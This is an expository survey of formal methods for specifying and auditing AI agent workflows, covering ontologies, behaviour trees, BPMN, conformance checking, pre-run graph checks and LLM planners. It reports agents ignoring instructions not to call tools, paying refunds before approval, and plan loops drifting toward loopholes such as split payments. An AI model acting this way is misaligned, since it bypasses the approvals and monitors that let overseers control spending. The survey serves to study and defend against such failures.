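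In one of their examples, a team at the University of Manchester needed new equipment for Eve, a laboratory robot that runs drug-discovery experiments by itself. The team described the work to suppliers with EXACT, an ontology of laboratory actions, which let them specify an "add" step down to the chemical, the type of plate and a volume of 20 to 100 nanolitres. They chose a machine that could transfer such small volumes. But EXACT had no terms for how the machine had to connect with Eve. The vendors misunderstood that requirement, the machine did not provide the necessary access to its software, and the team had to negotiate again. In terms of the five premises, this was a failure of coverage. Balakirsky and colleagues expected a widely accepted standard to prevent such mistakes, but it could do so only if it included the missing terms.

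There is little public evidence that anyone uses the task standard in practice. The guide to implementing it was still in preparation when the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Industry Activities* page projected its completion for December 2026. The Object Management Group (OMG), another standards body, put 1872.1 on a map of standards related to its own ontology of robot services, according to its *Reference to ontology and standards to be updated* (2024). *From Ontology Conformance to Admissible Reconfiguration* (2026), a paper on governing service robots, lists it among its references. These mentions suggest that specialists know the standard, but none describes a factory or product that runs on it.

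Ontologies for robot tasks in general have fared similarly. Zhang Sprenger, Corrales Ramón and Baier (2024), in *ORPP*, reviewed the literature and concluded that no ontology-based framework was advanced enough to fully operate an industrial process. One system they reviewed, for collaboration between people and robots, had a single test scenario, in which a person and a robot fill a tray together. Their review came out three months after the task standard, too soon to measure the standard's uptake, but it describes the field the standard entered. They responded by writing another ontology, because CORA did not define robotic processes in enough detail. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) added one more, for personal service robots.

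The standard that defines CORA, IEEE 1872-2015, is no longer active, because the IEEE removes a standard from active status if nobody revises it within ten years. In September 2025 the IEEE approved a project to write a new version. The task standard, which was meant to extend CORA, is still active.

### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees became common in robotics without a comparable standard. Game developers invented them to control characters, and roboticists adopted them to coordinate skills such as moving, grasping and charging. The leaves of a tree are actions and conditions, and the nodes above them determine which leaf gets its turn. The refund task could look like this:

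```
Sequence: refund the order
├─ check-identity
├─ Fallback: approval if needed
│   ├─ condition: the order total is $500 or less
│   └─ get-approval
└─ pay-refund
```

The software that runs the tree sends a signal called a tick down from the root at regular intervals. Every node that receives the tick returns success, failure or "running" to its parent. A sequence ticks its children in order, stops if one fails, and succeeds only if all of them do. A fallback, or selector, ticks its children in order until one succeeds, and fails only if none does.

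For the $620 order, the identity check succeeds but the condition fails, so the fallback moves on to `get-approval`, which sends the request to the manager and reports "running" until an answer arrives. If the manager agrees, the fallback succeeds and the sequence moves on to the payment. If the manager refuses, `get-approval` fails, the failure passes up through the fallback to the sequence, and `pay-refund` never receives a tick. The tree can therefore represent the refusal, which the PDDL action in the previous section left out, provided that the programmer makes `get-approval` report failure when the manager says no.

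The diagram does not fully determine what the agent does, however. Suppose the customer decides to keep one of the two $310 items while the manager is still deciding. Some fallback nodes start again from their first child at every tick. Such a node would retest the condition with the new total of $310 and let the payment through without waiting for the manager. Other fallback nodes resume the child that was running, so the agent would keep waiting. Both kinds could appear in the same diagram under the same name. *Behavior Trees in Action* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2020) calls behaviour trees a pragmatic language that is "not fully specified", because projects can extend it with new kinds of node, even for a single model.

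Two years later the same group searched the code-sharing site GitHub for robots that use behaviour trees. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports 658 trees in 169 projects and examines a random sample of 75. The trees were small enough to read, with 26 nodes on average, a depth of five and about three branches at each node. Sequences made up 56% of the control nodes and fallbacks 21%. Most of the rest were decorators, which change what a single child does, for example by retrying it up to ten times.

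Use of the two main behaviour-tree libraries in open-source projects grew almost tenfold from 2018 to 2021. Ghzouli and colleagues suspect this was largely because the navigation software of ROS, the most widely used open-source robotics framework, adopted behaviour trees as a core component. Developers who used that software got behaviour trees with it, without first having to agree on a definition of a task.

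That convenience makes auditing harder, because much of a tree's meaning is in program code that the diagram does not show. In the refund tree, `pay-refund` appears only as a named box, and the diagram would look the same if the code behind it split large payments in two. How much logic is left to code seems to depend on the tools. Decorators made up 19% of control nodes in the library that comes with a graphical editor, and 6% in the one without, where developers could write the same logic directly in Python. Most of the sampled models were too entangled with the robot's other software to examine separately.

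Ghzouli and colleagues also found that developers mostly reused a task by copying its tree and editing the copy. A shop that did this might correct its approval rule in the tree for web orders but leave the old rule in the tree for phone orders.

### Orders that simulators can process

Since at least the 1990s, armed forces have tried to write orders in a formal language instead of free text so that simulators could act on them. An early attempt, CCSIL, was part of a 1995 training programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It could express commands reasonably well, but according to *C-BML History and Standards* it was so complex that soldiers did not want to use it. A later US Army project looked for a language exact enough for software and still usable by people. It was intended for officers at command systems, for simulators and, eventually, for robots.

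The result was a family of battle management languages. Blais and Alstad, in *Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) Phase I Standard*, describe the coalition version as a common language for plans, orders, requests and reports. Its successor is called C2SIM. Languages of this kind break an order into slots and restrict what can go into each one. Take the order "A Company is to secure the bridge by first light so that the battalion can cross." In simplified form it becomes:

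```
action:        secure
ordered by:    battalion headquarters
performed by:  A Company
where:         bridge-12
when:          no later than 06:00
why:           enables task crossing-1
```

Whoever fills in the slots has to decide which bridge is meant and when first light begins, so that a simulator can move the right unit to the right place. The form records the order's purpose only as a pointer to another task on the list. It has no obvious place for a reason that is not itself a task, such as the one behind the shop's sentence about common sense.

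The clearest trial result comes from a NATO demonstration in 2007. De Reus and de Krom report that eight software systems from five nations worked together on a brigade-level land operation, and that work in 2008 prepared for an experiment with military staff and real command systems. The demonstration showed that systems built in different countries could exchange and process each other's messages, but not whether commanders who use the grammar make fewer mistakes than commanders who write prose, which is closer to what the shop wants to know. Armies also started with an advantage, since their doctrine already defines many of the words in an order.

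### From an ontology to a set of agents

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, June 2026) applied an ontology directly to LLM agents. A human expert describes the field with the Basic Formal Ontology, an upper ontology that, like SUMO, supplies general categories, three of which matter most here. An independent continuant is a thing that persists through change, such as a patient or an order. A process is something that happens to it over time, and a role is a position it holds in relation to something else, such as employee of a company.

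An LLM then works out which agents the field needs. It lists the processes and the data each one reads or writes, then groups processes that use much of the same data into one role. The agent in that role sees only the data its processes need. The LLM also derives invariants, conditions that must always hold, from the policy rules in the ontology and the preconditions of its processes. Sterling's reason for this division of labour is that LLMs are worse than people at creating ontologies but good at reasoning over finished ones. To check the invariants, the expert can follow one patient or order from start to finish and look for forbidden changes that no invariant blocks.

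The agents cannot change shared data themselves. They send proposed changes to an adjudicator, an ordinary program that Sterling calls the meta-agent. It can read all the data. For each proposal, it computes the data that would result and tests every invariant on it. Each test can pass, reject the change or escalate it to a person. The adjudicator makes the change only if all tests pass, and it logs every decision, with the reason for each refusal.

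Sterling's example of why this is necessary is two agents that share a $100,000 budget. One tries to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it, and neither agent can see what the other is doing. The shop's order of two $310 items has the same problem if a different agent handles each refund. An adjudicator with the invariant "no order has more than $500 in refunds without an approval" would allow the first refund and stop the second.

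Sterling proves two main theorems about this design. Informally, they are:

- **Invariant preservation.** If the data satisfy the invariants at the start, they satisfy them in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose.
- **Audit log integrity.** Every decision by the adjudicator adds exactly one entry to the log, whether it accepted, refused or escalated the change, and no entry changes afterwards.

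The first proof shows that no sequence of changes can lead to a forbidden state, because only the adjudicator can change the data and it never makes a change that breaks an invariant. The guarantee holds even if an agent hallucinates or someone has planted malicious instructions in its input. Sterling wrote about 10% of the appendix that contains the proofs and had an LLM write the rest, correcting errors along the way. Unlike Abdulaziz and Lammich's proof about their plan validator, these proofs have not been checked with a proof assistant.

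The theorems hold for whatever invariants the system has, and Sterling states that the system will enforce even a poorly specified one. If the $500 limit applied to each payment separately, for example, the adjudicator would approve both $310 payments and correctly log that every invariant held. The guarantee also doesn't cover a human supervisor approving a change that breaks an invariant, although the log will record it. And it depends on the harness reporting outside events correctly, so a wrong delivery date from the courier would enter the data as a fact.

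Sterling built the system for two kinds of office work, billing for drug tests under Arizona's public health programme and disclosing software vulnerabilities. An agent with outdated information can easily misapply the billing rules. Suppose a patient has gone more than 90 days without a positive test and is therefore entitled to three of the expensive, definitive tests in 90 days. The patient takes one on 23 March, and it is negative. On 26 March a cheap screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test to confirm the result. The programme will not pay for it, because the positive screening moved the patient into a group that gets only one definitive test every seven days. A billing agent that still has the patient in the old group would wrongly promise payment. Sterling presents the method as a case study and reports no comparison with agents that work from prose,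 so it is unknown how many such mistakes the method prevents in practice.

### From robots to office agents

Agreeing on a standard task ontology for robots took seven years, and few people appear to use it, even though many robots have only a short list of skills such as moving, picking and placing. An office agent that can run commands or write emails has far more possible actions, and what an action does often depends on its content. For example, an agent can use the same email tool to confirm a refund or to promise one that the shop never approved. A general ontology of office tasks therefore has worse prospects than the one for robots.

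A shop does not need one, though. It needs exact meanings for the few words that payments depend on, such as "delivered", "order total" and "approved", and the payments go through a single tool. The office agent has an advantage over the robot, which has to infer from camera images whether a part is in the tray. The shop's database already records the locker deposit and the handover as separate entries, or can be changed to do so.

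The contrast in uptake also suggests that a formal vocabulary is more likely to stay in use if working software depends on it. The comparison is rough, because behaviour trees control a robot while an ontology only describes its world, and developers need the control first. But Sterling's design resembles the behaviour-tree libraries in that the ontology becomes part of the program that runs the agents, so an outdated definition would soon cause visible problems.

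Military doctrine had also fixed much of the vocabulary of battle management languages before anyone formalised it, as billing rules and the numbering system for software vulnerabilities had for Sterling's two applications. Many offices have no such vocabulary to start from. The refund policy falls in between. The shop can define "delivered" in an afternoon. It could also list the obvious cases of "clearly at fault", such as a wrong item or a parcel its own staff packed badly, but customers will keep bringing cases that are not on the list. The adjudicator could escalate those to a manager, who would have to decide them without a definition.

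## Workflow languages and checking an agent's record against them

When an agent passes a doubtful refund to a manager, the shop must also specify what happens to the request while the manager is deciding and where it goes after each possible answer. Companies usually diagram these steps in a workflow language, most often BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), which the OMG maintains. The related field of process mining compares these diagrams with logs from office software, and researchers have begun to apply its methods to the traces of LLM agents.

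### A refund in BPMN

A BPMN diagram consists mainly of tasks, gateways and events, with arrows between them. A task is a unit of work. Gateways split and merge the flow. An exclusive gateway sends each case down one branch, while a parallel gateway starts all its branches at once and, where they meet again, waits for all of them. Events are things that happen, such as the arrival of a request or the passing of a deadline. In plain text, with events in round brackets and exclusive gateways in angle brackets, the shop's process looks like this:

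```
(request arrives)
      │
check identity
      │
<total over $500?>
  ├─ no ──> pay refund ──> (refunded)
  └─ yes ─> manager decides
                 │
            <approved?>
              ├─ yes ─> pay refund ───> (refunded)
              └─ no ──> send refusal ─> (declined)
```

"Manager decides" is a user task, BPMN's term for a step that a person carries out through software. The process waits there for an answer, and the designer can attach a timer that passes the request to a deputy after two days. Designers can easily forget the gateway after the user task, which tests the manager's answer. Deng and colleagues saw an action go ahead after a rejection in four n8n workflows, three of which had no such test.

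Software can execute these diagrams as well as display them. Fillies, Fillies and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows*, describe SemTalk, which turns BPMN diagrams into programs for LangGraph, a framework for building LLM agents. Some tasks run as ordinary code and some open a dialog for a person. An "agentic task" hands the step to a language model with its own prompt and list of tools. The diagram determines when a step runs and where the case goes next, and the agent determines only how to do its step. Gateways evaluate a fixed expression over stored values, so no language model would decide whether $620 is more than $500. (Three of the four authors work for Semtation, the company behind SemTalk.)

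SemTalk also lets an agent call a BPMN process as if it were a single tool. The agent makes the same call whether one model or a long process with its own approvals will do the work. If the agent's trace contains only the call "refund order", an auditor also has to open the record of the inner process to find out whether a manager approved the refund.

### Tokens and soundness

A workflow diagram can look reasonable even if the process it describes can get stuck halfway. To detect this, researchers translate the diagram into a Petri net, a simpler kind of diagram with exact rules. A Petri net has transitions, drawn as boxes, and places, drawn as circles, which hold tokens that mark how far a case has got. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place the transition has an arrow to.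 An exclusive choice is a place with a single token that only one of several transitions can remove, and a parallel split is a transition that adds tokens to several places.

A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place and one end place, in which everything else lies on some path between the two. It is sound if three conditions hold when a case begins with a single token at the start:

- Whatever has happened so far, the case can still finish.
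- When the case finishes, no tokens are left anywhere else.
- Every task can occur in at least one run.

*Soundness of Workflow Nets* calls the first two the option to complete and proper completion.

Suppose the shop wants to save time by starting the identity check and the approval together. The designer draws a parallel split but merges the branches with an exclusive gateway, which passes on each token as soon as it arrives. The identity check takes seconds, so its token triggers the payment before the manager has looked at the request. The approval token later triggers a second payment, violating proper completion, and the customer receives $1,240.

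The opposite mistake is to send only large orders to the manager but merge the branches with a parallel gateway. A $40 order produces one token, the gateway waits for two, and the customer never gets an answer. If a final task "update the accounts" needs a token from both the "refunded" and the "declined" branch, it can never run.

A program can find such errors before the process is first used. But soundness depends only on the flow, so a process can be sound even if payment comes before the manager is asked to approve it. A sound diagram also does not guarantee that an agent will follow it.

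### Replaying the $620 order

Conformance checking compares a log with a process model. Rozinat and van der Aalst (2008), in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, replay each trace in a Petri net and count tokens. If the log contains an event whose transition cannot fire, the program adds the missing token and carries on. Let c be the number of tokens consumed, p the number produced, m the number missing and r the number remaining at the end. For a single trace, the fitness is

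f = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

The model for large refunds is "identity, approval, refund", with four places called start, checked, approved and end. Suppose the agent pays the $620 before asking the manager, so the trace is "identity, refund, approval".

| Event | What the replay does | c | p | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (begin) | puts a token in start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| identity | moves it to checked | 1 | 2 | 0 |
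| refund | finds no token in approved, adds one, moves it to end | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| approval | moves the token in checked to approved | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| (finish) | removes the token from end | 4 | 4 | 1 |

One token remains in "approved", so r = 1 and the fitness is ½(1 − ¼) + ½(1 − ¼) = 0.75. A manager might accept that score for a complicated process, even though the agent broke the one rule that protects the shop's money.

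Averages over many cases can hide even more. Rozinat and van der Aalst use an invented insurer with 1,459 claims, 51 of which skipped a required consultation with an expert. The fitness of the whole log is about 0.995, but only the 252 high-value claims needed the consultation, so about one in five of those skipped it.

The replay shows where the problem is, because 51 tokens are left over just before the consultation and 51 are missing just after it. Rozinat and van der Aalst suggest that the model may lack an option to skip the consultation. They show that adding one makes the log fit perfectly, but leave the final interpretation to someone who knows the business. An auditor should be wary of that repair, since it changes the model to allow the violation. They also point out that a model that allows any activity at any time fits every log, so a fitness of 1 can be meaningless.

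Before the replay, the method removes all events that correspond to no task in the model. This filters out the agent's harmless look-ups, but it would also filter out `split-payment`, the action that turned one large payment into two small ones in the planning example. The remaining events, an identity check and ordinary payments, could then look like small refunds. Rozinat and van der Aalst define a separate measure of how much of the log the model covers, and an auditor would also want to see the list of discarded events.

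### Alignments

Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe alignments as the current state of the art. An alignment matches the trace with the permitted sequence that is closest to it. Where the two agree, the alignment has a synchronous move. An event that the model does not allow at that point is a log move, and a required task that the trace lacks is a model move. For the order that the agent paid too early, one best alignment is:

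| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | identity | – | refund | approval |
| Model | identity | approval | refund | – |

The table shows the auditor that approval came only after the refund, which is far more useful than the figure of 0.75.

Alignments also yield a score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the best alignment's cost to the cost if nothing matched. If every unmatched move costs 1, the trace above scores 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. The next table shows the results of both formulas for five possible traces of the $620 order.

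| Trace | Replay | Alignment | Approval before payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity, approval, refund | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| approval, identity, refund | 0.75 | 0.67 | yes |
| identity, refund, approval | 0.75 | 0.67 | no |
| identity, refund | 0.67 | 0.80 | no |
| identity, approval (never paid) | 0.67 | 0.80 | no payment |

Asking the manager before checking the customer's identity is harmless, and the shop's text allows it, but it gets the same alignment score as paying before the approval. An agent that never asks the manager scores better than one that asks in the wrong order, because skipping the request produces only one unmatched move.

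Analysts can set the costs themselves, but if the shop raised the cost of a missing approval to 10, the result would be worse. The trace that paid the refund before approval has another alignment, in which the early refund is superfluous and a later refund is missing. That alignment still has a cost of 2, so the program switches to it. The worst case rises from 6 to 15, so the score improves to 0.87. The shop would also have to raise the cost of a misplaced refund. It is simpler to test the approval rule separately, report pass or fail for each order, and use alignments to explain the failures.

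Few organisations use conformance checking despite decades of research, according to Rehse and colleagues. They attribute this to heavy computation, the need for a process model, and a focus on the order of activities when companies also care about data and about who did what. A plain alignment would accept an "approval" event even if the agent itself caused it. Alignments also scale poorly, as Berti and van der Aalst (2020) point out in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, which argues for reviving token replay. The poor scaling hardly matters for a refund with five events, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls.

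### Stating only the constraints

The harmless trace lost points because BPMN is an imperative language: a BPMN diagram specifies the permitted sequences, and any other sequence counts as a deviation. A parallel gateway would fix this case, but an agent that is free to order its own steps will keep finding acceptable sequences that the diagram doesn't include.

In a declarative language, everything is allowed unless a constraint excludes it. The best-known such language for processes is Declare. Leaving aside the rule about 30 days, the refund policy might become:

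```
precedence(check identity, pay refund)
precedence(approve, pay large refund)
response(request, answer)
not co-existence(pay refund, send refusal)
```

Precedence means that the second activity may happen only after the first, so the second line is equivalent to the temporal formula (¬pay) W approve. Response means that every request eventually gets an answer, and the last line forbids paying and refusing in the same case. The checker will not flag an agent for looking things up, asking the manager first, or asking a manager about a $40 order. This flexibility means that the model no longer describes how to process a refund.

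Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, want to govern LLM agents mainly in this way. They call the rules around an agent its frame, and the agent decides freely inside it. In one of their examples, an agent must reject student assignments that arrive late. Step-by-step instructions would have it retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in a database and send an email. They propose that the three steps could be replaced by a single rule against deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then choose whether to send the email or update the database first.

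The replacement is weaker than it looks, because an agent that never deletes anything would satisfy the prohibition without informing anyone. Whoever turns steps into constraints has to notice which duties are lost. Calvanese and colleagues also observe that people typically use Declare to restrict what happens, without distinguishing obligations, prohibitions and permissions. When a customer never gets a reply, an auditor needs to know both that it is missing and who was obliged to send it.

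Some work varies too much even for a stable list of constraints. Case management starts from the file on a case and lets the person in charge choose what to do next. In CMMN, the OMG's notation for it, a model lists tasks that may become useful, the conditions that make each available, and milestones. If a customer claims that the shop was clearly at fault, the tasks might be to request photos, ask the courier or refer the case to a manager, with "fault decided" as a milestone. The record would show which options the agent had and which it took, but someone would still have to judge whether it chose well.

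### Mining the traces of agents

Process mining can also derive a model from a log. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) did this in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, using a small application in which three LLM agents evaluate arithmetic. They ran it 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and mined the resulting traces.

The developer had instructed the manager agent in prose to delegate the work and not to call tools itself, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools directly. Another agent used the parentheses tool although the formula had no parentheses, because the model had sometimes added its own. Fournier and colleagues propose fixing the manager with one line of configuration that gives it an empty list of tools. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, which current models have long surpassed, so the result is weak evidence of how often a newer agent would ignore such an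 instruction. The method is more applicable to newer agents, since it found the breach without a rule written to look for it.

They also calculate how many runs this analysis needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a path that agents take with probability q, the number of runs n must satisfy (1 − q)ⁿ < 0.05. Their 290 runs would therefore reveal most paths that occur about 1% of the time. To have the same chance of catching a shortcut that a refund agent takes once in a thousand orders, the shop would need about 3,000 traces.

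Several papers from 2026 build on the same idea. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from agents' records within milliseconds and uses them to predict which runs will fail and stop them early. *TraceCompiler* (2026) turns traces into mostly deterministic workflows that can replace the agent for routine work. However, a mined model describes what agents usually do. If the refund agent usually pays before it asks, the mined workflow will do the same, and a trace with that order will look normal. *TraceCompiler* warns that workflows with irreversible actions on real accounts need approval steps beyond those it evaluates.

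*AgentLTL* (2026) starts from rules instead and adapts conformance checking to the tool calls of LLM agents. In its opening example, an agent answers the same question about a code base in two runs. It searches and reads the files in one run but looks at nothing in the other. The answers are identical, so a test that checks only answers would pass both runs.

### Checking the graph before the agent runs

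Developers who build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph often write the workflow as a graph whose nodes are model calls, tool calls, branching points and human steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from the code of four frameworks and checks it before the agent runs. Three of its six structural checks resemble soundness. One of these, for example, tests whether every node the agent can reach leads to an exit. When a check fails, the program returns a path that demonstrates the fault. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Those emails silently stop there, and a run-time monitor could not detect the fault until one arrived.

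Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with known mistakes included on purpose. Five had a structural defect and 10 had no human step, which the paper reports as 27% and 55%. Because of how the workflows were made, these percentages are not estimates of how often real workflows are faulty.

The 55% figure comes from a check that tests only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere, and some of the workflows arguably needed none. The paper reports a precision of 0.75 for this check, with one false alarm, excluding arguable cases. This implies that the 10 comprise three clear violations, one false alarm and six arguable cases.

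An optional check, closer to what the shop wants, deletes all human steps from the graph and then searches for a route from the start to a sensitive tool. If one exists, the agent could reach the tool without involving a person. This check would flag the BPMN process above, because small orders legitimately reach "pay refund" without a manager and the search ignores the conditions on branches. The shop could pass the check by having separate tools for small and large payments and marking only the tool for large payments as sensitive. The tool for small payments would then have to reject a $620 payment itself.

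The program also has to identify human steps. In LangGraph workflows, it does this by checking whether a node's name contains the word "human", so it would misclassify a node called "manager_approval" as a model call.

Agentproof can also test ordering rules along every path. Across 15 such rules, it found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not triggered. But its rule language has no operators for referring to past events. The paper's rule for approving software deployments, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires the approval to come after the deployment. A refund rule written the same way would accept the sequence "identity, refund, approval", even though the approval comes after the refund.

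### Whether an approval takes effect

A human approval step may not control what happens next, even when it is well placed. Deng and colleagues ran their retail tasks and n8n workflows once with Approve and once with Reject, and also tested the frameworks that run agents. They checked the business data for rejected actions that were carried out and approved actions that were not completed. The retail tools came from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench.

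| Tested | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three models | 100 paired cases each | Approved actions completed: GPT-6.1-Sol 96, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 100, Claude Haiku 5.5 97. Rejected actions carried out: none |
| The same models | 3,300 further approvals | 3,232 completed (97.9%) |
| CrewAI | 672 approvals and 672 rejections, with a pause before the agent resumes | 336 approved actions omitted, no rejected action carried out |
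| Google ADK | Two approvals sent together, three tasks per model | One of the two actions lost every time |
| Agno | Four approved transfers per model whose condition no longer held | All carried out |
| n8n | 59 comparable workflows | Four acted after Reject (6.8%) |

The tests by Deng and colleagues show where the failures occur, but the rates do not measure how often deployed agents fail, because the team chose cases that seemed likely to cause trouble and reused them many times. In CrewAI, the framework stored the approval but, after the pause, had lost the record that a branch was waiting for it. In Petri net terms, the token had disappeared. A sound diagram does not prevent this, because soundness assumes that the software moves tokens correctly. When Deng and colleagues repaired the bookkeeping, all 672 approved actions went through.

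All four n8n workflows passed a static check for the presence of an approval step, despite their fault. Agentproof's search for routes around the human would also miss the fault, because the path after a rejection still passes through the human step. To find it, someone has to press Reject and see what the workflow does.

### Agents that choose their own steps

Static checks need a graph fixed in advance. Xavier and colleagues state that their guarantees no longer hold if the program changes its graph while running, for instance by adding an agent to a team. Many agents have almost no graph. Codex's loop would appear as a model call and a tool call with arrows in both directions. The agent could reach every tool in this graph without going through a human, so Agentproof's search would flag every sensitive tool, whatever order the agent's instructions prescribe.

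For such agents, the checks have to happen while the agent works or afterwards. Dantas and colleagues found run-time monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. Declarative rules suit run-time monitoring well, because a monitor can apply the precedence rule to each payment request without knowing what the agent plans to do next, and block the payment if the log contains no approval for that order.

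The shop could also keep the BPMN process and confine the agent to one agentic task, in which it reads the complaint, looks up the order and proposes an amount. The identity check, the manager's decision and the payment would remain fixed steps outside that task. The payment tool must not be on the agent's list of tools. Otherwise the agent could pay the $620 from inside its task, before the case reaches the gateway that would send it to the manager.

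## Combining language models with planners and plan checkers

A fixed BPMN process suits a shop whose requests nearly always follow the same steps. If requests vary more, a person or a program has to plan each one. Since 2023, researchers have divided this planning between language models and formal software in three main ways.

| Design | The language model writes | Formal software then |
|---|---|---|
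| LLM+P (2023) | A PDDL task file for each request | searches for a plan |
| LLM-Modulo (2024) | Candidate plans | accepts or rejects each one |
| Model checking of prose plans (2025) | A state model of the plan, and a temporal rule | tests the state model against the rule |

### The language model writes the task, a planner solves it

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a human expert has already written the PDDL domain file. The language model first turns each request into a task file, guided by one worked example. A classical planner, Fast Downward, then searches for a plan. Finally, the language model translates the plan back into English, or a robot carries it out directly. For the $620 refund, the task file has to contain the starting facts `requested`, `in-time` and `large`, and the goal `refunded`.

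Liu and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. On its own, GPT-4 solved 30% of the tasks in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, and 25% of the tasks about storing crates. With the planner, it solved 90% and 85%. Neither method solved any task in Floortile, where robots paint a floor without stepping on wet tiles. Without the worked example, the combined system solved no tasks in any domain.

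Most failures came from a faulty task file, such as one that left out which tiles were connected, so that no plan existed. A shop would notice such a failure, because if the language model left out `in-time`, the planner would find no plan and the customer would complain. But if it left out `large`, the planner would return "check-identity, pay-refund", a valid plan that never involves a manager.

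The auditor of such a system reviews the domain file once. For each request, the auditor then receives a few lines of PDDL and a plan that follows from those lines and the domain file. Nobody has to examine how the planner searched. The English summary is less reliable evidence because no program compares it with the plan.

### The language model proposes, critics reject

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models should do more than translate. In their design, the model guesses a complete plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, which the plan validator VAL can do for PDDL problems. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge qualities such as style or how well the plan fits a user's preferences. A controller combines the critics' objections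 into the next prompt, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts a plan or the attempts run out.

People help write the critics' domain model once per domain and fill gaps in the specification once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop that generates and checks plans, because correcting every candidate plan would take too much of their time, and because someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

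Any plan the loop returns satisfies the hard critics, but the loop may never return one. With VAL as the critic, language models solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a logistics domain. They solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and facts.

Critics are easier to combine than planners. The shop could use one critic for the deadline, another for approvals, and a soft critic to assess whether the shop was "clearly at fault". The auditor would also receive the rejected candidates, with the reason for each rejection.

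That history is worth keeping because the loop also rewards plans that exploit loopholes. A language model with 15 attempts and a list of objections will tend towards whatever the critics accept. After a rejection for lack of approval, the next candidate might begin with `split-payment`, the loophole that a flat validator accepts. The final plan alone would not show that the agent started using `split-payment` right after that rejection.

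### Translating a prose plan for a model checker

In the third design, the plan starts as prose and a language model formalizes it afterwards. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to turn each plan into a Kripke structure, which is a set of states, the possible starting states, the permitted transitions between states, and a label on each state listing the facts that hold there. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable. Each action becomes a transition that changes some variables if its preconditions hold, and a counter called "stage" keeps the actions in order. GPT-5 also writes the goal as a temporal formula, "eventually goal". The model checker NuSMV then searches for a run of the Kripke structure that violates the formula.

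The test plans came from PlanBench, a test suite created by Kambhampati's group, and the task was to separate valid plans from invalid ones.

| Language model | Accuracy with model checking | Cases without a verdict | Accuracy when it judged the plan directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

With model checking, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 96.3%, which combines a precision of 99.4% (the share of accepted plans that were valid) with a recall of 93.3% (the share of valid plans that were accepted). Ramani and colleagues left out of these figures the cases in which parsing failed and the checker could give no verdict. If these cases count as errors, accuracy falls to about 89%.

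GPT-5 was therefore more accurate, and three times as fast, when it judged the plan directly. Ramani and colleagues defend formal checking because a direct judgment carries no guarantee. But the formal guarantee covers only the state model, and they found that some of GPT-5's state models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. In the refund case, GPT-5 might omit the condition "approved" from the payment step. The formula "eventually refunded" would still hold, and NuSMV would pass a plan that skips the manager.

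An auditor here would have to read a new state model for every plan, whereas LLM+P needs only one human-written domain file for all plans. The shop could reduce this work by fixing the rule in advance, for example as (¬pay) W approve. The language model would then translate only the plan, but the auditor would still have to check that translation.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

All three designs began from the premise that language models plan badly. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. In their later tests on PlanBench, Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of the Blocksworld problems with no example. On the 600 problems in Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of Blocksworld, it solved none and GPT-4 solved one. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so the researchers concluded that the language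 models were mostly recalling plans that resembled ones in their training data.

They also argued from principle that a language model cannot be searching through possibilities, because it takes about the same time to produce each word however hard the problem is. They thought it could not check its own work either. When GPT-4 criticized its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, the results got worse, because it passed over correct solutions and ended on wrong ones.

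The argument about time is weaker for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, since they can write more for harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that such reasoning changes the original prompt. That may be true, but it matters little to someone who only needs a correct plan.

The comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, described earlier, used 360 tasks from eight competition domains. Each language model had one attempt at each task, without any tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

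| System | Tasks solved | With all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a common classical baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

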